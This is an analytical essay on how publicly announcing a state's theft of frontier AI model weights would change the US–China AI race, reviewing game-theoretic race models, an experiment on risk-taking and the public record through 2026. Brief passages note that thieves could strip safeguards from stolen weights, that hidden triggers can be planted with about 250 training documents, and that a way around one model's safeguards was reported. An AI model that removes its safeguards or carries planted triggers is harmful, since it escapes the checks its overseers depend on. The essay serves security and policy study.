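# How publicly revealing a state's theft of frontier AI weights would affect the AI race

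## What is stolen, who knows, and what going public changes

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its abilities come from its weights, a file of numbers learned in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A handful of companies, the leading ones American, build such models in competition with each other and with Chinese developers. The US and Chinese governments both treat this contest, commonly called the AI race, as a matter of national power.

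Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. It is a state theft when a government's own services, or others acting on its behalf, take the weights. After discovering a theft, the company and its government can tell the public, or they can respond while only the company, the governments concerned and a few legislators with security clearance know about it. How that choice affects the race depends on what the thief has gained and who learns something new from an announcement.

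### What the weights give a thief

The weights of one of today's leading models take up several terabytes, so getting them out of a company's network is difficult but possible, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board. She says the thief gets the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can then modify the model or build on it.

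Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent in computing per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, or structural design, and might be able to work that out from the weights.

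The model's safeguards offer little protection once the weights are stolen. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many safeguards are in the weights, and a thief could remove them and pass on the unrestrained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens a theft to an open release of the weights without the usual mitigations. A developer that meant to keep its model private has had less reason than one planning an open release to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

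A state that steals a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. China has less computing power in total than the United States. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Chinese firms can still train competitive models, but they are limited in how broadly they can deploy them and how many approaches they can try. The same limits would apply to a stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written blog post, Banerjee doubted that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a model stolen from OpenAI, because Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He also thought that a thief would learn little about how to do AI research from the weights alone.

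That missing know-how matters in other industries too. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Toner's center, told a US commission on China that the machines that print advanced chips are hard to build even with stolen designs, and that keeping them running takes decades of engineers' experience (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He added that companies are now digitizing such knowledge for AI agents to use, which makes more of it possible to steal by hacking.

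The stolen weights also don't contain the next model. Companies keep models internal for months before releasing them, so a state that wants to reach the frontier, rather than just follow it more closely, has to steal the newest internal model soon after training. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes this argument, and Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also calls the theft of unreleased models the real risk to American interests.

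*AI Security Priorities* allows that a theft could wipe out years of the lead, which is the distance between the most advanced developer or state and the next. That looks too high for China. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and Covino and Delaney cited estimates of seven to ten months. A theft can close that gap, plus however many months the stolen model was ahead of anything on public sale. An estimate of years would fit a state with no strong AI industry of its own. The thief's gain also fades, because the victim goes on to train a successor while the thief still has the old model.

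A model that can do AI research might break that ceiling. Toner testified that frontier companies increasingly rely on their own models, some unreleased, to automate their work, and a thief with enough chips could use a stolen model the same way. The AI Frontiers article argues that China's energy supply and willingness to build could then shift the balance of technological power in its favor.

Lohn thinks China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing, mainly because the best models have begun to give an advantage in hacking. When he testified in April 2026, outsiders could not test Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities from the American company Anthropic, so the Chinese government would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold backlogs of thousands of newly found software flaws, which are worth stealing for their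 own sake.

But Lohn called China's incentives mixed. Its developers compete for reach more than for the highest capability, offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. Its government blocks American AI services and worries that foreign models carry their designers' views or hidden triggers. Researchers have planted such triggers with as few as 250 training documents. The same worry would apply to a stolen model, because a thief cannot easily tell what else is in the file.

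### Distillation, trade secrets and people

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models this way. An outsider can also do it by sending a commercial model a very large number of questions through ordinary customer access and training on the answers. The copy gains some of the model's abilities, but no weights leave the company. Toner said that nobody can steal a whole model this way. Distillation can help a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. Lohn found it uncertain whether distilling another company's model breaks American law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

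People use the word "steal" for both distillation and the theft of weights, so the two are easy to confuse. The American accusations of 2026 against Chinese firms concern distillation, but news outlets reported them under headlines such as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Readers of those headlines might see little new in a later announcement that a foreign state had taken the weights themselves, though the loss would be far greater.

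Algorithmic secrets are the private methods that companies use to design and train models. They can be as short as a sentence, Toner said, and they often move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs. A state that stole only weights would have a working model but little help building the next one. If it also had the training methods, it would be far better placed to build a successor, though those methods alone would not give it a working model.

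### The public record to December 2026

No government, company or news organization has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none has come to light in the year since.

There have been other leaks and thefts at AI companies. RAND's 2024 study counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral that became public in January 2024. Neither was a state theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of its model designs, but had no known ties to a foreign government, according to the AI Frontiers article. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, guilty of economic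 espionage for taking confidential material that dealt largely with the company's AI chips. Toner told senators about this verdict and about a spring 2026 breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, in which hackers took four terabytes. In October 2026 intruders took datasets and billing records from the AI infrastructure company Fireworks. Investigators blamed a criminal group seeking money for the first of that month's two break-ins, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

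The closest thing to a case of state theft involves Mythos. On June 12, 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew both from the market. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the next day, citing one unnamed person, that the order came partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the order with the company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave a different reason, that Anthropic had allegedly refused to fix a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) repeated the suspicion but cautioned that nobody outside the government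 knew what evidence supported it. Even if the suspicion was right, access to Mythos would mean that the group could use the model, not necessarily that it had the weights.

An empty public record is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a theft could have gone undetected, or a company and its government could have discovered one and kept it secret.

### Who learns something from an announcement

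The table sets out who would know of a state theft under each way of handling it.

| Audience | Theft handled quietly | Theft made public |
|---|---|---|
| The thief | Knows of the theft, but may not know that the victim has found out | Knows that the victim has found out and that everyone else knows |
| The victim company | Executives, security staff and investigators know | All staff, customers and investors know |
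| The victim's government | Senior officials and the agencies on the case know | Every department knows and has to answer questions |
| Rival companies | Do not know, though they may suspect | Know that a competitor has lost a model and, if officials name the thief, to whom |
| Allies | Know only if the victim's government briefs them | Know, and may have to take a position |
| Third states | Know only what their own spies find | Know that a second copy exists, and roughly where |
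| Legislators | A few with clearance know and cannot speak about it | All know and can hold hearings |
| The public | Does not know | Knows as much as the announcement or leak contains |

The first row matters most. The thief knows about the theft whether or not it is made public, so it learns nothing from publicity about what it now has. It may learn that the victim has noticed, which is useful because it can then look for the leak or sensor that gave it away. But a private complaint from one government to the other would convey the same thing. Any further effect of publicity has to come through the other audiences.

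Going public can also change things by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose officials brief ten legislators separately about a theft. Each of them knows, but none can be sure who else does, and any of them can decline to act without having to explain why to voters. After an announcement, all ten know that voters know about the theft, and voters can see whether they act. Two governments at a summit are in a similar position. Both delegations may know about the theft, but as long as the public does not, they can carry on as if it had not happened.

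When a government formally names the state responsible for a theft (public attribution), it commits itself to defending that claim. A leak from an unnamed official leaves everyone room for denial, as the Mythos episode did. If the stolen model was unreleased, any account of the theft also reveals to the world, including competitors, that the model exists, regardless of who stole it.

Toner, writing about safety information rather than theft, distinguished disclosure to the public, to the government and to an outside auditor. She thought public disclosure does the most to close gaps in knowledge but may be the wrong choice for commercially sensitive or security-sensitive facts. A theft of weights is sensitive in both ways. The victim may not be entirely free to choose, though, because laws such as California's SB 53 require some reporting of incidents.

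### Counting only what publicity adds

The effect of revealing a theft is the difference between a world in which the theft is public and one in which it happened but stayed secret. Comparing a public theft with no theft at all would count damage from the theft as damage from the news. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could worsen race dynamics, but that warning concerns the theft itself. A rival with a working copy of a frontier model is closer behind whether or not the theft is reported.

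The remedy is to compare three situations. Let N be the outcome with no theft, Q the outcome when the victim's side handles a theft quietly, and P the outcome when the same theft becomes public. The total change then splits in two:

P − N = (Q − N) + (P − Q)

The first bracket is the effect of the theft and the second is the effect of publicity. In an invented example, a leading developer would spend six months on safety tests before releasing its next model if there were no theft. After a secret theft it would spend four, because its executives know that its lead has shrunk, and after a public theft it would spend three. The theft therefore accounts for two months of the three-month drop and the announcement for one, but an observer who sees only the fall from six months to three would blame the announcement for all of it. If the developer would have spent only two months on tests after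 a secret theft, the announcement would have slowed the race by adding a month of testing.

The government imposed export controls on Mythos in June 2026, a day before the press reported suspected Chinese access. Albergotti's article therefore did not prompt the White House to act, though anyone who remembers both events but not their order might think the controls were a response to the reports.

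Q is the hard quantity to estimate, because researchers cannot study a theft that was successfully kept quiet until the archives open. Governments also choose which thefts to announce, and they probably choose the ones they already planned to act on. If so, the announced cases will show more sanctions and hostility than the quiet ones even if the announcements changed nothing. News of a quiet theft can also leak. If the chance of a leak is p and the outcome after one is L, the alternative to an announcement is (1 − p)Q + pL. L could be worse than P, since the public would learn of the theft and its concealment together.

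### How publicity might change the race

Most of the worry about publicity is that it would speed up the race. Racing in the harmful sense means giving up safety, security or caution to reach a capability before a rival. Supposedly, every developer would learn from an announcement that one more competitor has a frontier model, and those who thought they had lost ground would cut corners to regain it. This assumes that developers other than the victim would learn something new, and that they would respond to a closer rival by hurrying. Neither assumption is obviously true, and a company might instead decide to secure its own weights first.

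Calls for nationalization, in which the state owns or fully directs AI development, would come through voters and legislators, who would argue that the state has to protect something so valuable if a private company could not. Officials who present the loss as a threat to national survival may then persuade the public to accept measures it would otherwise reject. But a government that knows of a theft that hasn't been made public may want control just as much. In April 2026, with no public theft of weights to cite, Lohn was already urging Congress to make its support for AI developers conditional on assurances that they can protect their technology.

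Retaliation depends on public anger. A leader who could ignore a secret theft may lose public support for ignoring one that has been revealed, and each response invites another from the other side. The most doubtful step in this argument is that voters would care enough about a copied file to punish a leader who doesn't retaliate.

Those who favor naming the thief expect it to deter the next theft, because the accused state would lose standing and perhaps trade and the cooperation of the victim's allies. This can work only if those losses are large relative to the value of a frontier model and the victim could not impose them in private.

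Going public would also complicate talks between the rivals, for instance over limits on dangerous AI. A government that has publicly accused its counterpart of theft will find it awkward to sign an agreement with it, and the accused government will be denying the theft. But the negotiators on both sides may have already known about the theft, in which case it had damaged their trust before anyone announced it.

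The case for secrecy is that both governments can keep their responses small because neither has to satisfy an audience. This works only if the secret is kept and officials choose restraint. They could instead respond covertly, and more harshly than they would be willing to defend in public.

These claims cannot all be true in their strongest forms. If publicity deters the thief by committing the victim to retaliate, it also makes retaliation more likely whenever deterrence fails. If voters hardly care about stolen weights, the risk of escalation is lower, but the threat of retaliation is also a weaker deterrent.

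## What race models say about knowing a rival's position

The fear that publicity would speed up the race rests on the claim that developers who learn a competitor is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. Economists and political scientists have examined this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. None of their models includes a theft or a public announcement, but several compare competitors who know each other's positions with competitors who don't. This comparison helps separate the effects of publicity from those of the theft.

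### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simple model that much of this work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

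A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's win than its own. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad.

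Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this under three assumptions about what the teams know:

- **No knowledge.** Teams don't know any capabilities, even their own. They all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), where n is the number of teams.
- **Own capability only.** Weak teams gamble and strong teams can afford to be careful. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1).
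- **Everyone's capability.** The winner's safety depends only on enmity and on the gap between the best team and the second best.

Safety is capped at 1 in each case. The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. A higher µ means that capability matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

| What the teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
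|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns. Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on µ. When teams know only their own, only weak teams are reckless, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When teams know everything, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close, and close races remain fairly common. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging secrecy where capability or enmity is high, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

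### How the lead determines safety

Once the victim's side has discovered a theft, the two competitors know roughly where they stand, because the thief has the victim's model and the victim knows it. Neither knows everything; the thief, for example, may not know how far along the victim's next model is. Of the three conditions, though, full knowledge fits this case best.

Call the lead Δ and suppose that the leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can overtake. Because its capability is lower by Δ, it then has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about s − Δ. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

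s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

The paper reaches this result for the same reason. At this level, the follower's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk.

### A worked example

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leading developer is 0.6 ahead of a foreign state. The state steals a model, which cuts the lead to 0.2. The theft then becomes public, and the scandal raises enmity to 1.

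| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft (N) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Theft handled quietly (Q) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Theft made public (P) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 80% |

Safety falls by 0.55 in total, 0.50 from the theft and 0.05 from the publicity. In this model, publicity can do harm only by raising enmity, because it can't shrink the lead and the two competitors learn nothing new from it about their positions.

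How much of the lost safety comes from the theft and how much from the publicity depends on how hostile the competitors were to begin with. If enmity starts at 0.4, a lead of 0.6 is enough for complete safety. The same theft cuts safety to 0.50, and a scandal that doubles enmity to 0.8 cuts it again to 0.25, so publicity causes a third of the total loss. Enmity can't rise above 1 in the model, so publicity can do the least harm between competitors who are already bitter rivals. The Soviet atomic spy cases offer some evidence on how much spy scandals really raise hostility.

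Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's temptation to overtake limits the leader's safety, so the e in the formula is how much the follower would mind losing. After a theft, the follower is the thief, while an announcement mostly angers people in the victim's country. If the model gave the two sides separate enmities, that anger wouldn't lower the leader's safety. Publicity would lower it only if the accused state also became more hostile, perhaps because of sanctions or the humiliation of being caught. This assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. If luck plays a part, the leader might lose, and its own hostility then matters too.

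Followers other than the closest one also don't affect the leader's safety. If another American company is 0.1 behind the leader and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is already down to 0.125. A theft that brings a foreign state to within 0.2 of the leader doesn't lower it further.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states compete, and each one's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

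exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how reliably a small performance advantage leads to victory. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, whatever its performance. At m = 6, a state with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the leader's safety is again the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

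Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they find they are far apart and cut corners when they find they are close. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when both capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, as long as decisiveness is below about 6. Above that, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a state little, so even close rivals who can see each other's capabilities stay fairly careful.

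They expect decisiveness to be high in the last stages of a race, or when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models fit the second description quite well. In 2023 they could still cite experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AI to match humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The case for treating the AI race as decisive, and public knowledge of capabilities as dangerous, is therefore stronger than it was in 2023.

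News of a theft may not make a race safer, even if public knowledge of rivals' positions does so on average. That average includes races in which competitors discover a wide gap and relax, whereas competitors who hear of a theft always learn that a gap has narrowed. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that espionage can itself make capabilities known to both sides. In that case, much of the dangerous knowledge arrives with the theft, before any announcement. Developers who weren't involved would still learn something from an announcement, but what they would infer is a separate question.

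The paper illustrates its results with four historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. In the missile race of the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that know they are far behind don't try to compete. There is only one case for each combination of gap and information, so the cases illustrate the results but aren't evidence for them. Still, the missile case is a useful warning that a mistaken belief about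 a rival's progress can intensify a race as much as a correct one.

The basic model fits a theft badly because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, while a thief with a working copy of a dangerous model can cause one without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If neither state knows any capabilities and enmity is 0.8, their formula implies that safety falls by a fifth when the loser accounts for a quarter of overall safety. This drop in safety is another harm from the theft itself, whether or not anyone announces it.

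### When a follower catches up

A smaller lead isn't always more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many rounds between two states that can see each other's progress. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every round it can either deploy the technology or wait, which gives it a chance of moving up a level. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build is riskier than deploying a weaker version it understands better. In one example, the chance of disaster from each deployment is 11 percent for the most powerful version and 1 percent for the weaker one. At the third level, deployment is safe.

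A follower with little chance of winning waits, but a fairly capable one that would hate to lose may deploy a system it barely understands. If that follower catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, so the risk falls. A close race is therefore safer than one where the follower stays behind if enmity is high and the follower is capable, but more dangerous if enmity is moderate or the follower is weak.

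By this logic a theft could make the race safer, the opposite of the result in the worked example. But the model assumes that no state can deploy AI beyond its own knowledge. Stolen weights come without their makers' know-how, so the thief could deploy a powerful system that it hardly understands.

Stafford and colleagues discuss theft only briefly. They expect that if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other, bitter rivals at the same level would take fewer risks. But openness would also turn incapable followers into capable ones, which could raise the risk dramatically, and it would give a state with a temporary advantage a reason to use it while it lasted. A developer that has discovered a theft has such a temporary advantage, whether or not the public knows about the theft.

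In this model, more enmity never lowers the risk, but it can raise the risk in jumps. The follower gambles once enmity, multiplied by a measure of how well its current technology performs, passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and the performance measure is 0.45. At an enmity of 0.8 the product is 0.36 and the follower waits, but at an enmity of 1 it is 0.45 and the follower gambles. A scandal that raised enmity by the same amount without crossing the threshold would not change the follower's choice. Publicity may therefore not always have the small, smooth effect it has in the worked example.

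Rivals may also be able to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, the leader shares some technical discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. A follower that has already stolen what it wanted has less reason to accept such a deal.

### Hidden progress and slowing down together

Rivals might also hold back without striking a deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast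 as safety research does.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

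Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy a model, after a lag L. A firm can now race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the lag is six months and g is one half, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work. Whatever the lag, firms race at low hazards and can sustain pacing at high ones. At hazards in between, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, though they may still race. Firms could therefore gain by letting outsiders report on their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

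This is an argument for regular monitoring, and a single announcement of a theft is a poor substitute. In the middle range, each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with the other pacing, and races forever once something isn't. The threat of that response keeps both firms pacing, so an actual discovery would end the restraint that the prospect of discovery had protected. If two rivals had been pacing and one of them treated a theft as a breach, the race would start when it found out, whether or not the theft was made public. At present there is little restraint to lose, because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop, according to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

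Whether firms stop racing can depend on how much they trust each other, as well as on what they observe. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing only permanently and that learn of a rival's stop after a delay. Each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they might stop at once or never. In that case, making detection faster can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop. Only very fast detection makes an immediate stop stable again.

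Trust here means a belief that the other side would stop if its rival did. A theft could push this trust from intermediate to low, but it shows that a state wants the technology badly, which is only weak evidence that the state would refuse to stop. The officials whose trust matters most would already know about the theft, so announcing it would lower trust only if it changed their minds or led to their replacement by people who trust the rival less.

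Gan studied a more extreme kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its findings about capabilities at once. In his illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a rule common to all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Full publication would slow the labs just as much, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research adds.

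A theft shares a model in one direction only, so it falls far short of this ideal. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. If companies expected rivals to steal every new model, a lead would be worth less to them and they would have less reason to hurry. They would have to know about the thefts to expect this, so publicity could in principle slow the race. But companies seem more likely to respond by improving security than by slowing down.

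### Where the models disagree about openness

| Model | What becomes known | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team's capability | Worse than complete ignorance; compared with knowing only one's own capability, worse at high enmity but sometimes better at low enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The rival state's capability | Better, unless small advantages nearly decide the race |
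| Stafford and colleagues | Nothing new, since states always see each other's progress | No comparison; closing a gap can help or harm |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Internal progress before deployment | Makes restraint easier at intermediate hazards |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | That a rival has stopped | Usually helps, but can do harm at intermediate trust |
| Gan | The research findings themselves | Better, if every lab publishes everything at once |

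Part of the disagreement comes from how often competitors can act. In the two models where they choose once, knowing a rival's position can only change how hard a team competes. When they can respond to each other repeatedly, each can use that knowledge to make its restraint depend on the other's. Openness therefore looks better to people who think the leading developers might slow down together than to people who think they will race regardless.

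The models also differ in what developers learn about their rivals. Learning that a rival is holding back can make a race less intense. From news of a theft, however, developers would learn that a competitor has moved closer, and this kind of information does the most harm in the one-shot models. The results that favor openness are therefore a good argument for monitoring but a weak one for announcing a theft.

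### An experiment on falling behind

Real people may not behave like the competitors in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a test with 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned the player more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

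The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

The results about race position come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices. In the clearest pattern, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Position had a weaker effect. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first-round choices, this effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players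 who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of doing so again.

So the paper's title overstates its findings. The experiment gives some evidence that competitors take more risks when they fall behind, and stronger evidence that they copy each other's risks. It can't show what announcing a theft would do, because the players always knew their positions, and setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If AI developers also respond more to each other's risks than to falling behind, other companies' reactions would depend less on news of the theft than on whether they saw the victim cut its safety tests afterwards.

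### Sabotage, war and domestic politics

One objection to these models is that they leave out most of what makes a theft between great powers dangerous. The competitors in them can't attack each other, and each acts as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. Bova and colleagues list lobbying, monitoring and punishment among the real-world behaviors that the simplest model omits.

Including war in the race models could reverse some of their conclusions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead is safe because the follower can't catch up. But a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes this danger worse, because states will find it hard to measure each other's AI capabilities and may disagree about who is stronger. A theft that narrows the gap could give the follower less reason to attack, so the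 race models may overstate the harm theft does.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised it. Discovering a theft reduces that risk for the victim, with or without an announcement.

Sabotage gives competitors another option besides racing and accepting defeat. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals in which the United States and China would restrain each other by threatening to disable or destroy each other's data centers. A theft victim able to carry out such an attack could regain part of its lead without developing any faster. In the worked example, restoring the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise safety from 0.25 to 0.50. However, attacking a data center might also raise enmity or start a wider conflict.

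The most serious gap in these models is domestic politics, because publicity brings in legislators, voters and investors who can change what a government wants and is able to do. Emery-Xu and colleagues address this slightly by assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy chooses less safety against a careless autocracy than against another democracy. But the modeler still chooses the level of enmity, so the rise from 0.8 to 1 in the worked example is an assumption. Only evidence about how governments and voters react to espionage can show whether that rise is too large or too small.

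## What competitors infer from an announced theft

The race models take each competitor's knowledge as given. When a company or government announces a theft, uninvolved developers and states have to infer what has changed. Economists would call the announcement a signal, something people can observe that is informative about things they can't. A competitor could conclude that the model was worth stealing, that its owner's security had failed, or that the thief may now be near the frontier. The competitor's reaction depends largely on how much of this it already believed.

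### What would be news, and to whom

If the stolen model was already on sale, competitors have tested it and know how good it is, so they learn almost nothing from hearing that a spy agency wanted it. For an unreleased model, the announcement may be the first public sign that it exists. A competitor that had thought itself level with the victim might then bring forward its next training run. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives an example of how quickly developers can react to news of progress. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But a mathematics project is much cheaper to start than a training run, and developers can speed one up without skipping safety tests.

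Other states might respond by trying to steal the model as well, though the most capable intelligence services would hardly need the encouragement if they already thought theft was feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, wrote that AI companies' security could not prevent theft by state actors. They reported that most observers put the companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the strongest states. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting level 2, according to AI Frontiers. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night. A less capable state might be more influenced by the announcement, especially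 if the victim published details of how the thief got in.

Other AI companies would have reason to check their own networks, but strict security slows a company down. AI Frontiers noted that completely isolating systems can delay development and deter recruits, and that each company would prefer others to pay for fixing the software they all use. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a lab that gives up 10 percent of its speed for security may fall behind other labs, even though the country would be better off if they all did it. A public theft could ease this problem, because investors and customers would ask every lab the same questions at once. If the labs all tightened security together, the announcement would slow the race a little.

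Competitors couldn't improve their security quickly, though, because good security has to cover every supplier of hardware and software. AI Frontiers warned that companies that invest only after a breach may be too late. Competitors also have no agreed standard to adopt. In 2026, the think tank IFP was still recommending that US agencies write consensus guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

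News that a thief may be near the frontier matters most to companies just behind the leader. If a Chinese agency stole the leader's newest model, an American company in second place could fall to third. It would have to guess whether the thief had enough chips to use the model widely and enough skill to improve it, and a worried executive could easily overestimate both. If officials didn't name the thief, the executive would have even less information.

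The thief's own next steps don't depend on whether the theft is made public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts a scenario called AI 2027, in which the leak of a model's weights to a foreign power sets off a rush to copy and scale up the system.

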